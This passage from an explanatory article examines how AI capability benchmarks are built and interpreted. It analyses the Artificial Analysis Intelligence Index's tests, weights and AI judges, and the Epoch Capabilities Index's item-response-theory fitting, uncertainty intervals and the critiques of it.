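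Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute that last result to low scores. If a model scores 3% and the prediction is 6%, the error is only three points but 100% of the score, so it is better to run such tests than to predict their scores. The two researchers think ARC-AGI-2 measures the same kind of reasoning as the earlier version, and that using both averages out some noise. They see "no good substitute" among the other tests for measuring that reasoning.

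### One ability or many separate efforts

Researchers disagree about why a common factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each separately because customers want them all.

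Benchmark scores can also correlate highly when the skills they measure are unrelated but developers work on both. Suppose two such skills each improve by 10 points a year, and individual models typically differ from the trend by 5 points in either direction. The scores would correlate at about 0.84 across models released evenly over four years, but only about 0.08 across models released within six months.

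*One Capability or Many?* found some evidence that release date matters in this way. Earlier studies had linked the common factor to model size, but among frontier models it was linked to release date, and the computing power used in training added little once the researchers took date into account. This result fits both developers improving everything at once and a single ability that improves over time, so it doesn't settle the question.

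Psychologists have had a similar argument since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores. Krakauer distinguishes this statistical pattern, which researchers have found many times, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. The pattern could also arise if different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. In AI models, it could also arise because they learned from much of the same text.

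Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agent tasks, and its models became excellent at those without becoming exceptional at advanced maths. A single underlying ability should have raised both. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is also evidence for the contingent world, since a company that could improve everything at once would have less reason to buy such data. But training on that data might still help with other tasks.

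A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. If one ability determines scores on all benchmarks, models should rank in their usual order on it from the start. If abilities are separate, the order should be different, at least until developers start working on that kind of task. But outsiders don't know which tasks are unusual for a model, because they haven't seen its training data. Unusual tests also get more attention when top models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may exaggerate how separate the abilities are.

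*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models and found a correlation of 0.53 between creativity and general capability, lower than the 0.73 typical of Epoch AI's benchmarks. Noisy grading probably explains some of the gap, because correcting for differences between judges raised the correlations with Artificial Analysis' tests by 0.04 to 0.13. The result suggests that general capability carries over only partly to creative tasks, though developers may also have trained their models on creative writing.

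The sudden rises on ARC-AGI are weak evidence that it measures a separate ability, because scores on a hard test can stay near zero while a single ability grows, then climb quickly once models reach the level the test requires. Comparing gains on closely related tests is more useful. Claude Opus 5, for instance, improved far more on ARC-AGI-3 than on the Witness puzzle games. If the gains came from one broad ability, they should have been more even, unless Witness was harder to improve on.

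An experiment could settle more than any of these comparisons. A developer could give one of two copies of a model extra training on a single kind of task, such as coding, and test both on subjects the training left out. Large gains in those subjects would support the deep explanation, and gains confined to coding would support the contingent one. An outside researcher could try this on a model with downloadable weights, but only the leading developers can do it with their best models.

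## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one suite run by one tester

If models' scores on different benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, an average of several should be a steadier guide to general capability than any one of them. The Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis has published since January 2024, is a composite index, meaning a single number computed from several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself, which avoids the mixture of testers and settings in developers' release tables. But it still has to decide which tests to include, how to put their scores on one scale and how much each should count.

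### Nine tests in four categories

Version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests. Each of its four categories counts for 25%:

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produce reports and other files for long business projects, using thousands of source documents |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out workflows across simulated office apps without breaking business rules |
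| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Complete software, data and security tasks by typing commands |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carry out research workflows by typing commands |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
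| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert questions from a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam |

The tests range from 40 tasks to 3,000, and some of the smallest have large weights. CritPt, Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench-Science have 176 tasks in total but account for 35% of the index. Suppose a model scores 60% on every test and each task is pass or fail. Miller's formula then gives the index a standard error of about 1.5 points, excluding AA-Briefcase, which is scored differently. The three small tests contribute about three quarters of the variance. A lead of less than about 3 points could therefore come from the choice of tasks, though repeated attempts should reduce that figure somewhat.

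### Common settings and hidden questions

Artificial Analysis gives models instructions but no worked examples. It sets the temperature to 0 for models that answer without reasoning first and to 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends something else. Models without reasoning can write up to 16,384 tokens, while reasoning models can write as many as their developer allows. The software retries a failed request up to 30 times. Staff review any requests that still fail, and the firm doesn't publish results distorted by persistent failures.

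The firm describes these as identical conditions, but the temperature, output limit and reasoning effort can differ between models. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its low and max effort settings, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. The 23-point gain is far larger than the gap between the leading models, so a score on the index means little without its effort setting.

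Both Terminal-Bench tests run in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that shows the model its full history and never summarizes it. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, it leaves out the memory features that developers build for their own models. Artificial Analysis tests combinations of model and harness in a separate Coding Agent Index.

Claude Fable 5's index score partly reflects answers from Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards passed questions to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, and Artificial Analysis counted Opus 4.8's answers.

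Five of the nine tests have hidden tasks or answers: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode, CritPt and AA-Omniscience. Together they make up 60% of the index, compared with about 20% in June. Most of the hidden tasks are only semi-private. Outsiders can inspect a sample AA-Briefcase project about due diligence, but Artificial Analysis doesn't count it towards a model's score.

### Making one number from unlike scores

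On HLE-Diamond, CritPt and the two Terminal-Bench tests, the score is the average success rate on a single attempt. GDP.pdf gives credit only for answers that meet every criterion. FrontierCode gives partial credit, but a change that fails any essential check scores zero. AutomationBench-AA similarly gives credit for the share of objectives a model completed, but none if it broke a rule. A score of 50% can therefore mean that a model completed half the tasks or that it earned half credit on every task.

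AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index. Accuracy, weighted at 10%, is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The second score, weighted at 5%, is 100% minus the hallucination rate. That rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of, say, admitting that it doesn't know.

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The two models tied under the test's own scoring rule. The index currently gives accuracy a weight of 0.10 and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 0.05, so Fable 5.1 would get 8.1 points and Fable 5 would get 8.4. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question would get 5 points, because it would never give a wrong answer.

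AA-Briefcase needs the most conversion. For each task, AI judges compare two models' submissions and pick the one with the better analysis, then the one with the better presentation. Another comparison depends on how many items each submission passes on a checklist. The firm combines the results into an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other. It then converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1:

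score = (Elo − 500)/2000

Ratings below 500 count as 0 and ratings above 2500 count as 1. In July, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1720, which converts to (1720 − 500)/2000, or 61%. At a weight of 15%, that adds 9.15 points to the index. Fable 5's rating of 1574 converts to 53.7% and adds 8.06 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 146-point lead means winning about 70% of comparisons, but here it makes a difference of only 1.1 index points.

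The formula's constants, as well as the official weight, determine how much AA-Briefcase counts toward the index. If the firm had used a range from 1000 to 2000 instead, the same lead would have added 2.2 points, as if the official weight had doubled. More generally, for a given weight, a test affects the ranking more when models' scores on it are further apart.

Elo ratings also change when new models join the comparison. To keep old index scores stable, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model. Two models' ratings may therefore come from comparisons with different sets of other models.

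### AI judges from the same companies

An AI judge may favor work by a model from its own developer, perhaps because the two models write in a similar style. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Software picks one judge to give each verdict instead of having all three vote. It gives the judges similar shares of the work and always assigns a given checklist item to the same judge.

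Using three judges reduces favouritism but doesn't remove it. Suppose a Claude model and another model are equally good, but a Claude judge picks the Claude model 60% of the time. If that judge graded everything, the Claude model would gain about 70 Elo points, or half an index point. If it is one of three judges and the other two are neutral, the Claude model wins 53.3% of comparisons and gains about 23 Elo points, or less than 0.2 of an index point.

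If the OpenAI judge favours OpenAI models as much as the Claude judge favours Claude models, the two biases cancel when a Claude model is compared with an OpenAI model. Both would still have an advantage over models from Meta or Moonshot, which have no judge on the panel.

The panels grade only AA-Briefcase. A single OpenAI model, either GPT-5.6 Luna or GPT-6 Luna, grades each of HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience, GDP.pdf and FrontierCode, which together have 45% of the index's weight. For the first two, it compares the reply with an official answer, which requires little judgement. GDP.pdf's criteria and FrontierCode's standards for acceptable code require more, although the GDP.pdf judge isn't told which model wrote the answer.

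A change in August suggests that the choice of grader usually has little effect on scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three graders, from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and updated another test at the same time. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point. The largest gain, 2.7 points, went to Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, not to an OpenAI model. This is reassuring about the tests with official answers, but the graders weren't judging style or quality.

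### How far the weights have to move

Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points when version 5.0 came out, and Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 57. The two scores may come from versions 5.0 and 5.0.1, which differ only in how they grade CritPt. Astra scored higher than any other model on both science tests, so it was ahead of Opus in science and behind it on average in the other three categories.

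Suppose Astra led by 5 points in science. For Opus to be 1 point ahead overall, its average lead x in the other categories must satisfy

0.75x − 0.25 × 5 = 1

so x is 3. If science had a weight of w and the other categories shared the rest equally, the models would tie when 5w = 3(1 − w), or w = 37.5%. Other assumptions about the science lead give different results:

| Astra's assumed lead in science | Opus's average lead elsewhere | Science weight at which they tie |
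|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 3 points | 37.5% |
| 10 points | 4.7 points | 32% |

With a 10-point lead in science, the lower-ranked model would move ahead if 7 percentage points of weight were shifted to science. Artificial Analysis made a larger change in June, when it raised the weight of agent tasks from 25% to 34%. The order of these two models therefore depends on a choice of weights that reasonable people could make differently, and a 1-point gap could also be chance.

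An 8-point lead is much harder to erase by changing the weights. Even if the trailing model led by 10 points in science, science would have to make up about 58% of the index for the two models to tie.

Equal category weights are simple, but they suit few buyers exactly. A law firm, for example, may not care about physics. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indices for law, engineering, healthcare and other fields, which combine some of the same tests in different ways.

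### Why the tests keep changing

Artificial Analysis has replaced much of the index during 2026, mainly because of saturation and the risk that developers would train for public tests. Version 4.0, released in January, dropped the academic test MMLU-Pro, the programming test LiveCodeBench and the AIME maths exam. It added tests of professional work, factual knowledge and physics. The best score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*.

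In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it was saturated, and moved to harder versions of two agent tests. Version 4.2, released in September, removed GPQA Diamond for the same reason. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that the frontier was moving too fast to wait for version 5. Later that month, version 4.3 added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA.

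Version 5.0 followed on October 28 and removed the original Humanity's Last Exam, GDPval-AA (a test of professional tasks), and two other tests, one of scientific programming and one of long documents. None of the ten tests in version 4.0 remains in its original form, though four have successors in the current index.

CritPt shows how such a replacement can change a score. The successor originally had 70 problems, but the index uses only 40 because seven frontier models solved the other 30 on all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and 40% of the rest would score 66% on the full set and 40% on the hard subset, which would lower its index score by 2.6 points with the same answers. The gap between two models that both solve the 30 easy problems would also become 1.75 times as wide, giving CritPt more influence over their order.

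Replacing saturated tests is reasonable if the aim is to separate today's best models. A blogger, datamager, reanalysed the firm's data with item response theory and found that only two of the tests then in use had a difficulty above the best models' ability. They proposed always keeping at least three such tests, but objected that every new version of the index prevents comparisons over time.

### The same model under two versions

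The change from version 4.0 to 4.1 in June makes that break easy to see, because several models have scores under both:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

The right-hand scores come from Artificial Analysis's announcement. Fable 5's earlier score comes from The Decoder, and the other four earlier scores come from a copy of the May 31 table in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). The Decoder's article supports the copied figure for Opus 4.8. It says Fable 5's score of 64.9 is 5.7% higher than Opus's, which implies about 61.4 for Opus.

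Readers cannot convert old scores to new ones by subtracting a fixed number, because the models lost different amounts. GPT-5.5 lost 5 points while Gemini and Kimi lost 11, so GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini grew from 3 points to 9 without any change in either model. Version 4.1 gave more weight to agent tasks, where Gemini and Kimi were presumably weaker.

Revising the index can also reverse the order of two models. Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in version 4.2, and the two tied at 53 in version 4.3. In version 5.0, Fable 5.1's best setting scores 50, which is 7 points behind Astra. These changes took place in less than two months.

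As with Terminal-Bench, a version change can make a newer model look worse than an older one. Opus 5 scored 63 in August, and Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October.

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models also widened with version 5. IT之家 reports that the best open model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5, counting Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its weights were not yet public. It attributes the change to private questions, which developers can't train on. That may be part of the reason, but Kimi did especially badly on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, whose questions are public. Developers may have had less time to prepare for these two tests, which were new to the index, or Kimi may be weaker at that kind of work.

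### The Progress Index

On the same day as version 5.0, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, which covers major language models released since November 2022. It uses item response theory to estimate the tests' difficulty and put the models on one scale, following the approach of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI Trends*, the firm uses the Progress Index to chart progress over time and the Intelligence Index to compare current leaders.

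When the Intelligence Index changes versions, it can compare an old model with a new one only if Artificial Analysis runs the old model on the new tests, which it often doesn't do. Globaia, a website that charts the AI race from 2023, stopped using the index in November because only the newest models had been re-scored on version 5. The Progress Index addresses this problem because it needs only a chain of overlapping results. If models A and B took one set of tests, and B and C took another, B links A to C.

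This method is more reliable when many models have taken both the old tests and their replacements. If only a few have, an unusual result for one of them can shift the estimated difficulty of a whole set of tests, and with it the apparent gap between older and newer models. The method also treats general capability as a single quantity, which is a simplification. In June, Gemini dropped 11 points while GPT-5.5 lost only 5, because the new tests weren't harder by the same amount for every model.

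The charts also show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. Many older models had no such setting, while a newer model's reasoning on a single task can cost several dollars. Part of the rise in the Progress Index may therefore come from using more computing power per answer, which the scale doesn't separate from improvements in the models themselves.

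## The Epoch Capabilities Index, one scale built from many tests

Artificial Analysis modelled its Progress Index on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes. The ECI combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). Google DeepMind funded that paper and employs two of its five authors, but Epoch AI owns the ECI and runs it independently.

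### Linking models that never took the same test

Suppose three models have taken two tests between them:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not taken |
| Model B | 73% | 27% |
| Model C | not taken | 50% |

A and C got the same score on different tests. B took both tests, beating A on the easy one and losing to C on the hard one, so C is probably the best of the three. Working out how far ahead C is requires a rule for turning scores into differences in capability.

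Item response theory (IRT), the method from educational testing, supplies one. In its usual form, it gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. Epoch AI treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point.

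If both tests in the example have a slope of 0.1, a score of 73% puts a model 10 points above the test's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it 10 points below. If the easy test's difficulty is 100, A's capability is 100 and B's is 110. B is 10 points below the hard test's difficulty, so that difficulty is 120, and so is C's capability. C is therefore 20 points ahead of A. By the same formula, A would have scored about 12% on the hard test and C about 88% on the easy one.

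These estimates all depend on B's scores. If a faulty harness had cut B's score on the hard test to 12%, the estimates of that test's difficulty and C's capability would both have been 130. C would have gained 10 points because of an error in B's result. In practice many models link the tests, but the data are still sparse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about 19% of the possible combinations.

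### What the slope does

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model at 150 on the index is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)), or 72%, on ARC-AGI and 1/(1 + exp(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%, on WeirdML.

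| Capability | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The first two rows are Epoch AI's, and the other two follow from the formula. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML, so ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty. But it's nearly useless for separating models with capabilities between 160 and 170, where WeirdML scores still rise by more than 11 percentage points.

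The slopes also mean the index isn't an average. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, notes that under IRT two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on different items. The same can happen with whole benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 70% on ARC-AGI and 50% on WeirdML, and another scores 50% and 70%. Both average 60%. If the two tests are equally noisy, the first model comes out at about 149 and the second at about 147, because a 20-point lead is more informative on ARC-AGI, the steeper test.

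### How Epoch AI fits the index

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, using only the scores. It makes no assumptions about how capability depends on release date, developer or computing power. The original method chose the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI has since replaced it with a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

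The Bayesian fit produces thousands of sets of plausible values, called draws. Each draw contains a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. Values that explain the scores well appear in more draws. A model's published ECI is its mean capability across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model is right, there is a 90% chance that the capability lies in that interval.

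Each benchmark also has its own noise level, which is highest when the expected score is near 50%. If scores on a benchmark typically miss the prediction by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, the statistical model uses a typical miss of 6 points when the expected score is 90%. A 10-point shortfall is therefore stronger evidence against an AI model expected to score 90% than against one expected to score 50%.

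Epoch AI includes a model in the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores fall between 10% and 90%. Scores close to 0% or 100% fit a wide range of capabilities, so four of those would barely narrow down a model's capability. Once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including those outside that range. Saturation can still be a problem for the ECI, because a new model that scored above 90% on every test would not qualify until someone ran it on harder ones.

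Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. The best models get most of their informative scores from those benchmarks.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave every predicted score the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) to 150. A model at 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one at 130. The scale has no maximum.

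### Which models the index can separate

These were the highest values for eight developers in the data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, before the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4:

| Developer | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
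| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4 to 157.8 |

These intervals come from an older technique, refitting the index to 500 random resamples of the data. They extend about 3 points either way for the top two models and about 2 for the rest.

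Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are less than a point apart, so the index doesn't show which is better. The six models below them are within about 2 points of each other, so their order is also uncertain. The gap between the two groups is more certain. Fable 5's margin of error is about 3.2 points and Kimi K3's is about 2.5. If their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is 4.1 points, which is smaller than Fable 5's lead of 5.2. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Kimi K3 by 4.4 points, with a margin of 3.9. Google's entry comes from its cheaper Flash line, which had overtaken the Pro model Google released in February.

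The errors are not really independent, because all the models share the same anchors. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, and the intervals tend to widen with distance from them. GPT-5.1, at 149.6, has an interval only 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 for Fable 5. If the fit had made the gap between the anchors slightly too small, so that every other distance was 5% too large, Fable 5 would be about 1.6 points too high and Kimi K3 about 1.4, but the gap between them would be wrong by less than 0.3. The calculation above is therefore probably too cautious.

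With the Bayesian version, a better way to compare two models is to count the draws in which one scores higher than the other. If Fable 5 scored higher than Kimi in 3,900 of 4,000 draws, the probability that it was more capable would be 97.5%. This probability already accounts for the shared errors.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This was 11.5 points above Fable 5's September score, a gain nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5. The trend in reasoning models up to June, extended to Fable 5.2's release date, gives about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score is at the top of that range.

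Comparing values from different months is risky, though, because each new fit can change the values of old models. An earlier fit by Epoch AI, with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a value of 142.5 with extended reasoning and 138.1 without it. The September data has a single value for the model, 146.9, with an interval from 145.2 to 148.3 that excludes both earlier values. GPT-5 stayed at about 150 in both fits, so the gap between the two models shrank by more than half even though Sonnet 4.5 itself hadn't changed.

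New data probably explains some of the shift. Epoch AI also now combines a model's different settings into one entry, apparently by taking its best score on each benchmark. The intervals account for noise in the scores but not for choices like this. Most of Fable 5.2's gain would remain even if scores moved 4 points between fits.

### Models with uneven abilities

The formula gives each model a single capability score. This works only because one common factor explains much of the variation in benchmark scores, but the remaining differences can be large. In the earlier fit, the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECI of 146.2 and scored 10% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini, at medium effort, had a lower ECI of 142.0 but scored 19%.

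Ho and colleagues found similar prediction errors that varied by company. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They chose a single number for simplicity and did not claim that it captured everything.

A highly specialised model may get a low general value even if it is excellent in its own field, so Epoch AI also publishes indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the same scale as the main one. Epoch AI explains that a model with a maths value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on maths tests as a typical model at 160 would.

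The single scale describes people's performance much less well than models'. Most people do well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and badly on GPQA's science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. If each test must have the same difficulty rating for people and models, a single capability score can't place people above a model on one test and below it on the other.

In August 2026 a group of researchers tried four axes instead of one, and added groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test-taker has four abilities, whose weights vary by benchmark. The researchers named the fitted axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. The best models scored above every human group on the science axis. On the fluid intelligence axis, which depends heavily on ARC-AGI, they were probably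 above average people but below experts.

This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did, so a single axis leaves out real differences between models. But the available scores are barely enough to fit four axes. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark had scores, and different runs of the same calculation settled on different axes. Fitting the axes required assuming that experts are at least as good as less expert people at every skill, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on the agentic axis.

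### Whether ten points are always the same amount

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, a chart of ECI values shows whether progress is speeding up, which raw percentages can't do.

Lewis argues that the equal steps come from the formula, not from the models. Under the formula, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. These gains are equal because Epoch AI used the logistic curve, the standard choice of S-shaped curve, and not because anyone measured them. Other S-shaped curves may fit the scores about as well. With one common lopsided curve, the complementary log-log, the last step takes only about three fifths as much gain in capability as the first.

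Lewis compares this with IQ. Test designers convert people's ranks into scores that follow a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition.

Lewis accepts that changing the curve wouldn't alter the broad picture much. The larger worry is that the method assumes every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Without this assumption, the method can't distinguish a jump in the models' capability from a change in the tests. The scores can still rank the models, but the distances between them are no longer fixed.

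Designers build new benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change along with the models. This matters for one of the index's best-known results, the finding in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In the September data, after the first reasoning models appeared, the top score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

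Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Reasoning models are especially good at such tasks. If the mix of tests shifted towards these models' strengths, some of that shift would appear in the fit as a gain in general capability. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, as Lewis would expect if the mix had shifted this way.

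Epoch AI checked whether the acceleration appeared in other measures. It did in a subset of maths benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, which sped up by 40% in October 2024, but not in WeirdML, which stayed the same test throughout. Lewis suspects that the maths subset and METR's tasks share the same flaw, because both join older, easier tests to newer, steeper ones. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, and it doesn't rule out a real acceleration. A better check would be to run more of the old and new models on one unchanged set of tests with a wide range of difficulty.

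The Rasch model, a simpler version of IRT, would give the unit a more consistent meaning. It requires every test to have the same slope, so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on each one. With Epoch AI's slopes, a gain of 5 points multiplies the odds by about 2.9 on ARC-AGI and 1.5 on WeirdML. But using the Rasch model would require someone to assemble a set of benchmarks with equal slopes. Lewis adds that the resulting scale would still measure the odds of answering benchmark questions, which may not rise at the same rate as the ability people care about.

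Epoch AI concedes part of this, warning that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 15-point gain multiplies the horizon by eight, so steady progress on the ECI appears as a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other. Neither chart can establish which shape is the true one. This objection applies much less to the ECI's ranking of models and to statements about expected scores on particular tests.

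### Few models and unequal test conditions

AI testers often have a few dozen models answering thousands of questions, whereas a school exam may have thousands of people answering a few dozen. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the results. They took realistic question difficulties and model capabilities from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers from them. Because they knew the true values in advance, they could check whether four estimation tools recovered them.

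Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical tools sometimes couldn't finish the calculation on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable results for questions and rankings when there were few models or when the models' capabilities didn't follow a bell curve.

The ECI avoids the first problem because it treats each benchmark as a single item, so it has only a few dozen items. The second problem may still apply. The index covers a couple of hundred models, but most have scores on only some of the benchmarks, and the leading models are close together on the scale. Epoch AI checks that separate runs of its calculation agree, which would reveal a calculation that failed to converge but not a wrong assumption about the curve. Jiang and colleagues' simulations used answers to individual questions, so they don't show how large the error in the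 ECI might be.

The scores also come from tests run under different conditions. Epoch AI combines results from its own runs, which use consistent settings, with scores reported by benchmark creators and model developers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the outside scores for a single benchmark generally come from different harnesses.

How much a better harness raises a model's ECI depends on the benchmark's slope. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. If a better harness added 10 percentage points to a model's score on its only test, its ECI would rise by about 2 points if that test were ARC-AGI and 5 if it were WeirdML. With ten equally informative tests and a better harness on only one of them, the gain would be a tenth as large.

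Averaging doesn't remove an advantage that recurs on every test. If a developer always reports scores from its own tuned harness and its rivals' scores come from a plain one, the fit will count the harness's entire effect as capability. The intervals don't reflect this bias, because they describe random noise.

Selective reporting could bias the index in the same way. Epoch AI accepts that developers may publish only flattering results, but says that its own tests and independent leaderboards reduce the problem because those scores appear whatever the outcome. This is a good defence for models that Epoch AI has tested widely, but a weaker one for a new model whose first scores come mostly from its developer's announcement. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which more careful testing wouldn't correct.

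### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic uses a version of the index to track how fast its models are improving. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced this version in its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic's version puts internal and external benchmarks on one scale and, like Epoch AI's, can estimate a model's capability from whichever of the tests the model has taken.

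A developer that adds private tests can keep measuring its best models after they have saturated the public benchmarks, and it can include models it hasn't released. Within one fit, Anthropic can compare a new Claude model with older ones even if it ran them on different tests.

Values from the two indices aren't interchangeable. If Anthropic's version put a Claude model at 165 and Epoch AI's put a rival at 160, the 5-point gap wouldn't show that the Claude model was more capable, because each fit has its own difficulties and slopes. Anthropic could set the same two anchor models to 130 and 150, but that would align the scales only at those two points. If the internal tests leaned towards coding, for example, models that were strong at coding would still come out higher in Anthropic's version.

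Anthropic's version could in principle compare Claude with rival models if the rivals had scores on enough of its benchmarks. Anthropic could run the rivals on its private tests, or the comparison could rely on their public test scores alone. If it used only public scores for the rivals, the private tests would help to place only the Claude models on the scale, and any difference in how the companies ran the public tests would affect the gap between Claude and its rivals.

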